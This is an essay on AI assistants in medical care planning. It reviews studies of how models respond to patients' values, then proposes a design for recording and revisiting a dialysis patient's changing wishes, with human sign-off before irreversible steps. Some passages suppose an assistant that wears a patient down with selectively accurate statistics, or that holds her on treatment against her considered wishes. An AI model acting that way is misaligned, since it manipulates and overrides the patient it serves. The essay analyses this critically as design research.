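A patient may tell an assistant what she cares about and let it work out which treatment fits. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, March 2026) tested how four models respond to such statements, using one cancer case and one heart case. Each model received each case once with no stated preference and 12 times with a statement from the patient, for example that quality of life mattered more than length of life, for a total of 104 answers. Each model rated how aggressive its own recommendation was, from 1 to 5.

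Every model always acknowledged the patient's values. Recommendations moved by an average of about half a point for Gemini 3 Pro and 1.1 points for DeepSeek-R1, with the other two models in between. Basu divides these shifts by the maximum of four points to get an index of 0.13 to 0.27. The paper also describes them as 3% to 7% of the maximum, which seems to be the result of dividing by four twice. When a statement implied a clear direction, DeepSeek-R1's recommendations always moved that way, while Gemini 3 Pro's did so 62.5% of the time.

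A small shift isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone with chest pain may need the same test whether she values comfort or a long life, and the study didn't include doctors' judgments of how far each recommendation should move. The differences between the models' starting points are more worrying. With no stated preference, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5 for aggressiveness, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0. That gap is larger than the average effect of anything the patient said.

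Basu also tried six prompts on GPT-5.2, using only the heart case. Two of them each raised the number of shifts in the expected direction from four out of eight to five. One made the model score each treatment against the patient's values, and the other made it disclose its own leanings before and after reading those values. Worked examples, and asking how the advice would change if the patient held the opposite values, produced bigger shifts but no more of them in the expected direction. Listing the patient's values first slightly reduced the shifts, and a second check by an "ethics auditor" changed nothing. None of the differences was statistically significant, and a gain of one answer is too small to justify choosing a prompt.

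Mishra and colleagues found models too responsive to what users asked for, while Basu found them not very responsive to what patients cared about. These findings could both be true, because a model may give way to a demand for a particular treatment and still make little use of the reasons a patient offers. Patients would then change the advice more by insisting on a treatment than by explaining their reasons. This is only a guess, since the studies used different models and measures.

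### Old instructions and confident predictions

Reminders can strengthen a wish that might otherwise have faded. Suppose a woman with severe lung disease once told her AI assistant she would never accept a ventilator. Before each clinic visit, the assistant reminds her of this and asks whether she still agrees. She says yes each time, perhaps because she doesn't want to seem inconsistent, and after two years the assistant has recorded eight confirmations of her refusal.

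The evidence for this effect is indirect. Kanwal and Tran review research showing that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak or uncertain, and that people persist with a failing course of action once they have invested in it. None of this research concerns software that repeats a patient's instructions. An assistant that never asked a patient again might leave her with an outdated instruction. It could at least avoid prompting her with her old answer by asking what she wants before showing it.

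A prediction can affect a family in a similar way. Suppose a hospital tells two brothers that their unconscious father would almost certainly refuse a feeding tube. One brother remembers him saying something different at Christmas, but now doubts his memory and keeps quiet. The family's decision then matches the prediction, and the hospital may count that as evidence that the model works.

In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), people were given scenarios in which they could give up a guaranteed reward. They gave it up in 10.6% of cases when their choice had not been predicted, 26.7% when an AI had predicted it and 36.6% when a human expert had. The scenarios follow a philosophers' puzzle in which giving up the guaranteed reward pays off if the predictor is accurate. The results therefore show that people take predictions seriously, but not necessarily that they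 do what a prediction says.

### Whether people act on the advice

The best evidence that AI advice alters medical care comes from an experiment at Chen and colleagues' hospital. For a month in 2025, they offered the chatbot to a random half of the patients booking appointments with participating doctors. The offer cut the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from about 87%, and raised the share that included a test by 2.7 points, from about 23%. Only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it. If the offer affected only those who used it, it cut their prescription rate by about 27 points (4.6 ÷ 0.17).

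Both changes match the chatbot's leanings, but the researchers recorded what doctors ordered, not what patients wanted. Doctors might have ordered extra tests to protect themselves from better-informed patients. But the changes were concentrated among doctors who said they welcomed patients' own knowledge, which suggests that patients were asking for them. In the months after the experiment, the rise in testing was still 1.6 points among the same patients, while the fall in prescriptions faded.

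Surveys and laboratory experiments give mixed evidence on how readily people follow AI advice. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), 300 participants rated inaccurate AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers and were inclined to follow them. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Luettgau and others in which a large majority of users followed personal advice from chatbots, even when the stakes were high. But *Lower trust in artificial intelligence than physicians coexists with high willingness* found no significant difference in how prostate cancer patients responded to a hypothetical AI's advice, whether it recommended treatment or monitoring. Most said they would consider the advice, then ask a clinician or do more research.

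*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that talking to ChatGPT or another person, compared with talking to nobody, had no effect on how much of a possible £97 prize participants decided to give to a malaria charity. With about 150 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, and giving to charity is very different from choosing dialysis. None of these studies followed seriously ill people deciding about life-sustaining treatment, so the size of the effect on someone like Ana is unknown.

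### Forms and doctors steer patients too

Even without AI, the way a choice is presented can influence what patients say they want. In *Structuring healthcare advance directives*, Chinese patients with advanced cancer received forms that differed in which goal of care, if any, was already selected. When life extension was the default, 66.0% of patients chose it, compared with 32.6% when comfort was the default.

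The study's conclusion that these patients had no deep preferences about treatment goes too far, since about a third of patients rejected the life-extension default and about two-thirds rejected the comfort default. The size of the effect is also hard to estimate because the two groups whose forms had no default differed widely, with 58.1% of one and 37.2% of the other choosing life extension. The life-extension default added only 8 points compared with the first group, but 29 compared with the second.

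Doctors steer patients by what they leave out. British doctors, for example, don't mention ventilation to people with ALS unless the patient asks. Doctors also make recommendations, which many patients want. A good recommendation draws on an examination and on years of seeing how similar patients fared, and the patient can ask the doctor to defend it.

AI advice can correct a human bias. In the Chinese trial, the chatbot reduced prescriptions of traditional medicine and antibiotics most among doctors who had prescribed them most. But a model may have its own bias, and millions of patients may use the same model. A second opinion may expose one doctor's bias because doctors' habits vary, while asking the same model again in a new conversation will probably reproduce its bias.

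### "Most people adjust to dialysis"

An influence informs Ana if it gives her something true and relevant that she can consider and reject. It bypasses her judgment if it would work just as well without her thinking, or if it works only because she hasn't noticed it. One way to check is to tell her about the influence. If the adviser says, "I mentioned home dialysis because you may not have known about it," the information is still just as useful to her. But an omission would stop working if the adviser told her, "I left out home dialysis because you might have chosen it." The check isn't perfect, because a frightening description of a risk may still sway her somewhat after someone points it out.

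Suppose the assistant tells Ana that most people adjust to dialysis. This is useful if she is still well and has just said that she could never live on it, because healthy people tend to expect dialysis to be worse than patients find it, and she can't know that from her own experience.

"Most people adjust" is also incomplete. Most surveys of people on dialysis miss those who hated it and stopped. In *Value Placed on Comfort vs Life Prolongation Among Patients*, dialysis patients most often said that if they became seriously ill, they would value care focused on comfort. Yet most would have wanted life-prolonging treatment if they had to decide that day. Both facts are relevant to Ana, and the sentence conveys neither. A fuller version would be that many people who stay on dialysis find it more bearable than they expected, that some don't, and that nobody can be sure which group she would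 be in.

Telling her that most people adjust has a different effect in her bad week, when she has months of experience and is asking to stop. The assistant would be answering her request with a statistic about other people. If it repeats this every time she complains but never explains what care she would have if she stopped, it is wearing her down, even though each sentence is accurate. To judge the assistant, somebody would have to read all the conversations and check whether it ever offered information that supported stopping.

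Researchers could also compare an AI assistant's effect on patients' wishes with that of a fair discussion. *DeliberationBench* (2026) does this for politics. It compares shifts in people's views after talking to one of six models with shifts in deliberative polls, in which a group of citizens studies balanced material and discusses it before answering again. A medical version could compare patients who talk to an assistant with patients who have several unhurried sessions with a kidney nurse. If the assistant's patients moved much further towards dialysis, researchers would have reason to look for pressure or missing information. Similar average shifts would offer only limited reassurance, because the assistant could still push some patients too hard towards dialysis and others too hard away from it.

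### Constructive alignment

Kanwal and Tran's proposal, constructive alignment, accepts that AI systems will change what people want and tries to set limits on how. Their model keeps track of a person's beliefs as well as her preferences, and separates what the system does from how it presents things. Besides limiting later regret and inner conflict, it has three further requirements:

- **Bounded influence.** Her preferences must not move too far from where they would have gone under some baseline.
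- **Epistemic integrity.** The system must not be expected to make her factual beliefs less accurate, where those beliefs shape her preferences.
- **Empowerment.** The less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

The accuracy rule is the most useful for Ana because it would forbid an assistant from keeping her on dialysis by letting her believe that dialysis was curing her kidneys. The statement "most people adjust" is harder to judge by this rule, because it could correct one belief while encouraging another, such as the belief that hardly anyone stops dialysis. Designers would have to decide in advance which beliefs matter and what the evidence shows about each.

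Bounded influence has a deeper problem. At each time *t*, it measures the distance between her expected preferences with the system and under the baseline:

Δ(*t*) = *d*(E[θₜ with the system], E[θₜ under the baseline])

One limit applies to Δ at every moment, and another to its sum over time. Suppose Ana would have a 20% chance of choosing dialysis if nobody mentioned doing it at home, and an 80% chance once the assistant tells her, so Δ is 0.6. If the designers capped Δ at 0.3, the assistant couldn't tell her. Kanwal and Tran intend this cap to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits the size, so breaking the news gradually wouldn't help. The sum is odder still, because it would reach 6 if she stayed glad of the news for ten months, but only 0.6 if a false scare shifted her just as far for one month. The accuracy rule should catch the scare, but no rule exempts the good news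 from these limits.

A different baseline would solve this. For education, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing a system with a human tutor. The equivalent for Ana is a good kidney nurse, who would have told her about home dialysis anyway, so the distance would be close to zero. But somebody would first have to decide what a good nurse says, and to whom, which is most of the original question. Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline, the distance measure and the limits for others to choose. They acknowledge that comparing with no intervention is unsuitable when a person's existing course is harmful, as in addiction, and that a system can only infer preferences and beliefs.

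Empowerment favours continuing dialysis, even though it sounds like the safest of the three. Ana can continue this month and stop next month, but she can't stop this month and resume next month. An assistant told to keep her options open would therefore favour treatment whenever it was unsure what she wanted, and would favour it more strongly the less it understood her. That may be right during one bad week, but it would be wrong if she had capacity, had thought it through and had decided to stop.

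## What a system would have to do to respect changing wishes

An assistant that always kept Ana's options open could hold her on dialysis against her considered wishes, and one that always acted on her latest message could end her life because of a bad week. A safer design would limit the software to keeping an accurate history of what she has said, asking her again when something has changed, and bringing in a person before anyone took an irreversible step. Researchers have proposed tools that do some of this, but none of the proposals below does all of it.

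### What to record

If Ana's record contains only "Never long-term dialysis," a doctor who reads it in an emergency can't tell when she said it, how ill she was, or whether she meant to rule out two weeks of treatment. Each entry needs her exact words, the question she was answering, the date, her state of health, her reasons and how sure she felt. It should also show who else was in the room, since she may say different things in front of her son.

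With invented details, her first three statements might look like this:

| When | Ana's words | Health at the time | Reason | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before her kidneys failed | "I never want long-term dialysis" | Tired, but living as usual | Dreads being tied to a machine | Very |
| After three months of dialysis | "I want to carry on" | Stable | The sessions are bearable and she wants more time with her son | Fairly |
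| In the bad week | "I want to stop" | Cramps, little sleep | Nobody asked | Nobody asked |

The gaps in the last row are useful too, because a surrogate can see from them that nobody explored the request. If Ana withdraws a wish while she has capacity, the assistant should mark the old entry as withdrawn rather than delete it. A doctor then won't mistake it for a current refusal, and her surrogate can still see what once worried her.

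The law requires less than this. Under section 7(b) of the Uniform Law Commission's model act, a health-care professional who receives an instruction must make sure that the instruction and its date are in the medical record. The section doesn't mention the patient's reasons, health or confidence.

Patients also need to see what the hospital has on file so they can notice when their plan is out of date. *Systems for electronic documentation and sharing of advance care planning preferences*, a review of 34 reports, found that about two-thirds concerned plans kept in electronic health records, and that only a third described even limited access for patients.

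### When to ask again

A fixed schedule can miss the changes that matter most. If the assistant asked Ana about dialysis every January, and she started dialysis in February and had her stroke in July, the latest entry would still be her refusal.

The assistant would do better to ask about a patient's wishes after events that tend to change them, such as a hospital stay, a new prognosis, the first months of a treatment or the loss of a carer. After a hospital stay, it could ask two weeks after the patient gets home and again after two months. This is probably better than asking on the first day, when the patient may still be angry about the food and the noise. These intervals are guesses. Arioz and Allsop (2025) reviewed AI tools for advance care planning and listed support for reviewing and updating plans among the uses that researchers have yet to explore.

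A change in mood needs a different response. If Ana's messages turn hopeless, the assistant should help her reach someone who can treat pain or depression. It shouldn't discuss life-sustaining treatment that evening unless she raises the subject.

Ana should answer before she sees her old answer or any prediction. In the Singapore workshops run by Sim and colleagues, participants likewise made their own choice about resuscitation before the prototype showed them its suggestion. If Ana's new answer differs from her old one, the assistant can ask what has changed and check again a few days later.

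Some people will not want these questions. Ana should be able to say "don't ask me about this unless my health gets worse", and the entry should record that request. Otherwise her surrogate might mistake a year of silence for agreement.

### What to do when old and new wishes conflict

The procedure depends on whether she can make the decision now:

1. If she has capacity, her present decision stands. The assistant makes sure it has understood her and passes the decision to her clinicians.
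2. If her capacity is in doubt, a clinician examines her. Treatment that can't wait continues in the meantime, and the clinician looks for causes that will pass, such as an infection.
3. If she lacks capacity, her surrogate starts from the last wish she expressed while capable, then considers her reasons for it and how she is now.

The assistant can remind people to repeat the examination, though it can't do the examination itself. Under the Uniform Act, a professional who finds that a patient lacks capacity must record the likely cause and how long the problem will probably last. If a doctor expects delirium to clear in five days, the assistant can remind the ward staff on day five to ask Ana again.

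The likely cause of a change in a patient's wishes affects how much weight the change deserves, but software shouldn't diagnose that cause. It should report what the patient said, as in "Ana wrote that cramps had kept her awake for three nights," so that a doctor can investigate. If it wrote "temporary low mood" instead, it would be guessing, and a tired doctor might mistake the guess for a finding.

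The last wish a patient expressed while capable of deciding is only a starting point, because it can rest on a mistake or on pressure from a relative. It is still a better starting point than her firmest or most frequent wish, because people generally agree that a capable person can replace her earlier decisions.

### Which actions must wait for a person

How easily someone can undo an action on a screen is a bad guide to its importance. An assistant can restore a cancelled dialysis booking in seconds, but that won't reverse the harm to a patient who has already gone two weeks without treatment.

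| Ana's message | What the assistant can do alone | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| "I'd rather have dialysis at home" | Record it and tell the clinic | Discuss whether it is possible |
| "Move Thursday's session to Friday" | Send the request | Check that the longer gap is safe |
| "I'm not going today" | Tell the clinic at once and keep later sessions booked | Speak to her the same day |
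| "Cancel all my dialysis" | Arrange an urgent call | Find out what she wants, assess capacity if in doubt, and plan her care |
| "I don't want CPR" | Record it and tell her doctor | Discuss it and write the medical order |

Starting treatment can also be irreversible, as with an operation, or with invasive ventilation in a country where doctors believe they may never withdraw it. An assistant should not accept such treatment based on an old message, just as it should not cancel dialysis based on one.

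Waiting for a clinician could end up overruling the patient. If Ana has capacity and wants to stop, every extra session is treatment against her will. The wait therefore needs a deadline. If no clinician has called her by evening, the assistant should contact the doctor on call. Ana doesn't need the assistant's permission to refuse, since she can stay at home or tell the nurse to take the needle out.

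### Comfort and distress after capacity is lost

Once Ana can no longer decide for herself, her behaviour is some of the best evidence of what dialysis is like for her. Suppose she pulls at the needle in five of the 12 sessions after her stroke, and dozes or hums to the radio in the other seven. If four of those five were with a nurse she didn't know, staff should bring back the familiar nurse before anyone concludes that she wants to stop. If she still fights most sessions a month later, despite numbing cream and a nurse she likes, her surrogate has a much stronger reason to think that dialysis is now bad for her.

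Staff should note what the patient did, what was happening at the time and whether anything helped. A single distress score would leave out these details. It could also be wrong, because a stroke can weaken one side of the face and make a contented person look miserable, while a sedated patient may look calm whatever they feel. People who know the patient should interpret the notes.

Earp and colleagues think that a patient's current attitudes may be clues to what she wanted before, or may deserve consideration in their own right. These two uses can lead to different conclusions. Ana's enjoyment of the radio is almost no evidence of whether she would once have accepted life after a stroke, but it is good evidence that she finds something worthwhile in her life now. The surrogate should know whether the evidence is being used to infer her past wishes or to understand her present ones. English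 law requires anyone judging a patient's best interests to consider both her past and present wishes and feelings.

### Letting patients choose the rule in advance

Ana could say beforehand how she wants others to handle a later change in her wishes, and how much leeway her surrogate has. She might write "if I can't decide any more, go by how I seem", or "stick to my last clear decision, even if I look happy". Section 7(a) of the Uniform Act allows instructions about how others will make a decision and whom they should consult.

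The objection is that the rule is itself an earlier wish, so it too can conflict with what the patient wants now. If Margo had written "ignore my happiness", her doctors would still have to decide whether she should die because of an instruction she can no longer remember writing. A second rule about when to drop the first would raise the same question.

The objection is correct, but choosing a rule still removes some conflicts. If Ana chose "go by how I seem", Dworkin could accept the rule because she chose it while capable, and Dresser could accept it because it serves her current interests. They would disagree only if she had told others to override her later contentment, and her surrogate would then at least know that she had considered the possibility.

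A prediction of which rule a patient would have chosen can't replace her own choice. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* draws on Buchanan and Brock's point that a directive is an act by which a person decides something, as well as evidence of what she would prefer.

Designers would still have to limit which rules patients can choose. A patient might want to write "keep treating me even if I fight it", but a form signed years ago is a weak justification for holding her down three times a week when she is frightened.

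### How the published proposals would handle Ana

Marchegiani's alternative to the P4 is a search tool, the Patient Preference Retriever. A clinician asks a question, and the tool finds relevant statements in the patient's messages and records. It quotes them word for word under "for" and "against", each with its date, context and a link to the original. For Ana, it could show the old refusal next to the newer messages about wanting to carry on.

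Marchegiani tries the idea on an invented patient, Alice, whose church taught that withdrawing life support from paralysed people is a sin. Alice often repeated this teaching. Lately she had admitted doubts to a close friend, but she still gave her family the old view because she feared their judgment. A fine-tuned model would probably follow whichever view appeared in more of her messages. The retriever would show both views and who heard each one. Dates alone wouldn't help, since she was expressing both views during the same period. But a reader who saw that only the friend heard the doubts might work out why Alice was contradicting herself.

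The tool still interprets what it finds. Marchegiani's sample output lists signing up as an organ donor as evidence against life-sustaining treatment, and "My faith is a big part of who I am" as evidence for it. Neither is strong evidence of whether the patient would want a ventilator. But a surrogate can see the quotation and dismiss it, which is much harder to do with a prediction given without evidence.

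The P4-assisted living will keeps the prediction and adds the patient's approval. In *Beyond presumed autonomy*, Diaz Milian and Bhattacharyya propose that people consent to a P4 while they have capacity, then check that the resulting living will fits their values and changing preferences. This answers the complaint that nobody authorised the model. What happens after the check is less clear. If the model keeps learning from Ana's messages, she hasn't approved its newer answers, but if it stops, it goes out of date. The living will would need to record which answers she approved and when.

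*The Advance Care Compass* (Biller-Andorno and Biller, 2021) proposes an app for building an advance directive. A user lists the good and bad parts of her life and gives each a weight. If the total is positive, the app suggests that she would want treatment aimed at cure if she lost capacity, and if it is negative, care aimed at comfort. She confirms or changes the suggestion, and can specify events, such as reaching a certain stage of dementia, that would move her towards comfort care. She and her doctor can simulate those events, and automatic reminders prompt her to check whether the result is still right.

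The app's first step, suggesting a treatment choice, is the weak one. It would have suggested comfort care to people like the locked-in ALS patients in Poland who rated their lives below zero, yet most of those patients still wanted the ventilator. Biller-Andorno and Biller recognise that someone who is badly off may still want treatment, so the app asks users to confirm its suggestion, but a suggestion can influence people even when they are free to change it.

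Their example also shows why a patient's reasons matter. Ms X, aged 82, wants comfort care at once if she falls seriously ill with COVID-19, because two friends died slow, lonely deaths in intensive care. If the app stores only the event and its weight, her doctor won't know that she was partly afraid of loneliness, which a hospital could ease if it now lets friends visit.

Weissglass and colleagues propose using predictors for best-interests decisions, which would help patients whose wishes nobody knows. They call this use a "safe harbour" in which developers could improve the technology. It would do little for Ana, who has said a good deal about what she wants.

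*Patient preference predictors revisited*, a 2025 article in *Critical Care*, reports that no predictor had entered clinical use 18 years after researchers first proposed one. It attributes this to a "substitutive design fallacy", meaning that developers merely built imitation advance directives, and not to ethical or technical objections. That explanation is hard to establish, since hospitals may also have avoided predictors because nobody had shown that they improved care. But the article's advice to design a tool around a particular decision and the time available to make it is good.

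The best combination for Ana's surrogate would start with the entries Ana approved, followed by quotations from her other messages. A prediction, if included, would come last and be labeled as one.

### Who may decide, and who answers for mistakes

*The Roboagents Are Coming!*, an essay in the *Hastings Center Report*, considers patients who appoint a chatbot as their health care agent. The chatbot might be a companion the patient has talked to for years, or one with no training on the patient's values. The essay calls for the law to clarify whether such an appointment could be valid.

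Several texts already bar software from serving as a patient's surrogate. The Uniform Act reserves that role for human beings, and so does the Hawaii Senate's *Uniform Health Care Decisions Act (modified)*, a 2026 bill. In England and Wales, an attorney for health decisions must be an individual aged 18 or over. Ana can still ask her human surrogate to consult the assistant's record. That is about the largest role these rules leave for software, and it is enough for the design described here.

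Software could still end up deciding in practice. *Minn SF 2567*, a bill introduced in the Minnesota Legislature in 2025, would allow certain organisations, as well as individuals, to act as default surrogate for a patient who has nobody else authorised to decide. If an organisation approved whatever its software recommended, a human signature would make little difference. To prevent this, the person who signs should have to give reasons in her own words.

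Participants in Sim and colleagues' workshops imagined several roles for the agent they had trained, from a tool that supports decisions to a proxy that makes them. An advocate falls between the two: it learns a person's preferences and speaks for her in conversations about care. An advocate fits the law better than a proxy does, but Sim and colleagues warn that someone must oversee when such an agent starts to act and when it must stop.

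Suppose Ana says "no dialysis at that clinic", the assistant stores "no dialysis", and a doctor withholds treatment. The software company should be responsible for changing her words, the hospital for letting an unchecked summary reach the ward, and the doctor for relying on it when her own words were available. The Uniform Act gives agents and health-care professionals immunity in specified circumstances, but a software company is not an agent or a health-care professional. Earp and colleagues want hospital policies that keep the medical team and family responsible for the decision. This is fair only if the team and family can check what the assistant tells them, which is another reason to link every entry to the patient's original words.

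Checking reduces privacy. A search through years of messages might reveal an affair or a loss of faith to Ana's son, and it would also expose the people who wrote to her. Marchegiani suggests that an impartial reader bound by confidentiality could review the results first. Ana could avoid most of the problem by keeping a small record for this purpose, with private messages included only if she chose to add them. The surrogate would then have less evidence, but Ana would have decided what to leave out.

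### Patients without surrogates

Most Americans have not appointed a health-care agent, according to Medical Futility Blog's *Default Surrogates* (2025). State law usually determines who decides for them, though in March 2025 Massachusetts, Minnesota and Missouri still had no statute naming default surrogates and were each considering one. Some patients have no suitable relative or friend. Medical Futility Blog's *Robot Surrogates* (2026) notes that a hospital committee, a single doctor or a public guardian, all strangers to the patient, may decide for them.

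According to NUS Medicine, the P4 project at the National University of Singapore aims partly to help people growing old alone. Rid and Wendler suggested that a preference predictor could have different degrees of authority. It could serve as a discussion aid, as a weak default that guides the decision unless a surrogate objects, or as a strong default that gives way only to compelling reasons. If a patient has no surrogate, nobody can object, so even a weak default would guide the decision. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes a further proposal, to give an algorithm decision-making authority ahead of relatives when no one has legal authority to decide.

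A better rule would require a named person from outside the treating team to review the evidence, with the power to challenge it. England has a similar rule for patients who lack capacity and have no family or friends to consult. When such a patient faces serious medical treatment, the hospital must normally instruct an independent advocate. The assistant can help earlier by prompting someone who lives alone to name a person while she still can.

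### Ana's four moments

- **(a)** When Ana says she never wants long-term dialysis, the assistant asks what she would want if her kidneys failed suddenly and might recover. She says that a few weeks would be all right. It records this with her reasons, and sends it to her doctor, who can correct any misunderstanding about dialysis.
- **(b)** The emergency team finds that answer and starts treatment without having to guess what "long-term" meant. Once she has capacity, the doctor asks whether she wants to go on. After three months she does, and the assistant marks her refusal as withdrawn.
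- **(c)** When she asks to stop, the assistant leaves her sessions booked and gets a nurse to call that day. The nurse learns about the cramps. If Ana still wants to stop after treatment for them, and has capacity, her doctor ends dialysis and arranges care for her as she dies.
- **(d)** After the stroke, her surrogate sees all three statements in order, including what the nurse learned. Staff first try to help Ana decide for herself. If she can't, dialysis continues for an agreed period while they note how she responds to it.

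The design works here largely because Ana's last settled wish and her present comfort support the same decision. Suppose that, during those three months, she had told the assistant, "If I have a stroke and can't follow a conversation, stop dialysis, even if I seem content." She had capacity, understood her options and gave her reasons. Now she has had the stroke and seems content, humming along to the radio. Even with a complete record, her surrogate would have to choose between following her earlier instruction, as Dworkin would, and putting her present interests first, as Dresser would.

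Nor would the record show whether the assistant's own messages had helped to form the wish.

### A study that would test the design

Researchers should start with scripted messages, which put no patient at risk. They could send the assistant 300 of them, from "cancel everything" to "I can't face this any more", and count how often it cancelled treatment by itself or failed to alert a nurse. Even with no wrongful cancellations in 300 independent tests, the true rate could be as high as about 1%, so the clinic should have its own safeguard.

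The next step would be a randomised trial in people with advanced kidney disease who still have capacity, because they can say whether the record is right. Half would have ordinary care planning with a yearly reminder. The other half would use the full design, with recorded reasons, questions after important events and a nurse to answer alerts. At a random point in the next 18 months, an interviewer who hadn't seen the record would ask each person whether they would want dialysis in several situations. The main result would be how often their answers matched what a doctor would have found in their record that day.

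Asking patients about their priorities at the time is better than asking afterwards. *Patient priorities and ICU care in adults receiving mechanical ventilation* points out that studies often ask in retrospect, when memory may distort the answers. Researchers should also count missing answers separately from wrong ones, because a doctor who finds no answer will probably ask the family, while one who finds an outdated refusal may follow it.

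If records matched for 70% of people under ordinary planning and 80% under the new design, the trial would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If a quarter died or dropped out before the interview, the researchers would have to recruit about 780 in all. Some participants should answer the same questions again a few days later. If only 90% give the same answers, the researchers shouldn't expect any record to match for much more than 90% of people.

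The trial should also compare how many people in each group choose dialysis, in case the assistant influences that choice. With 290 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference could be about eight percentage points, so the trial might miss a modest influence.

Researchers would learn less from the study about patients who lose capacity. If 5% did, that would be only 39 people, divided between the groups. Researchers could follow these patients closely and compare their surrogates' decisions with the last answers the patients gave while they still had capacity, and with staff notes on the patients' comfort. But they would have to pool several trials before drawing conclusions.

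The design would fail the test if its records were no more up to date than the yearly ones, or were more accurate only because the assistant had talked patients into keeping to what they had already said.
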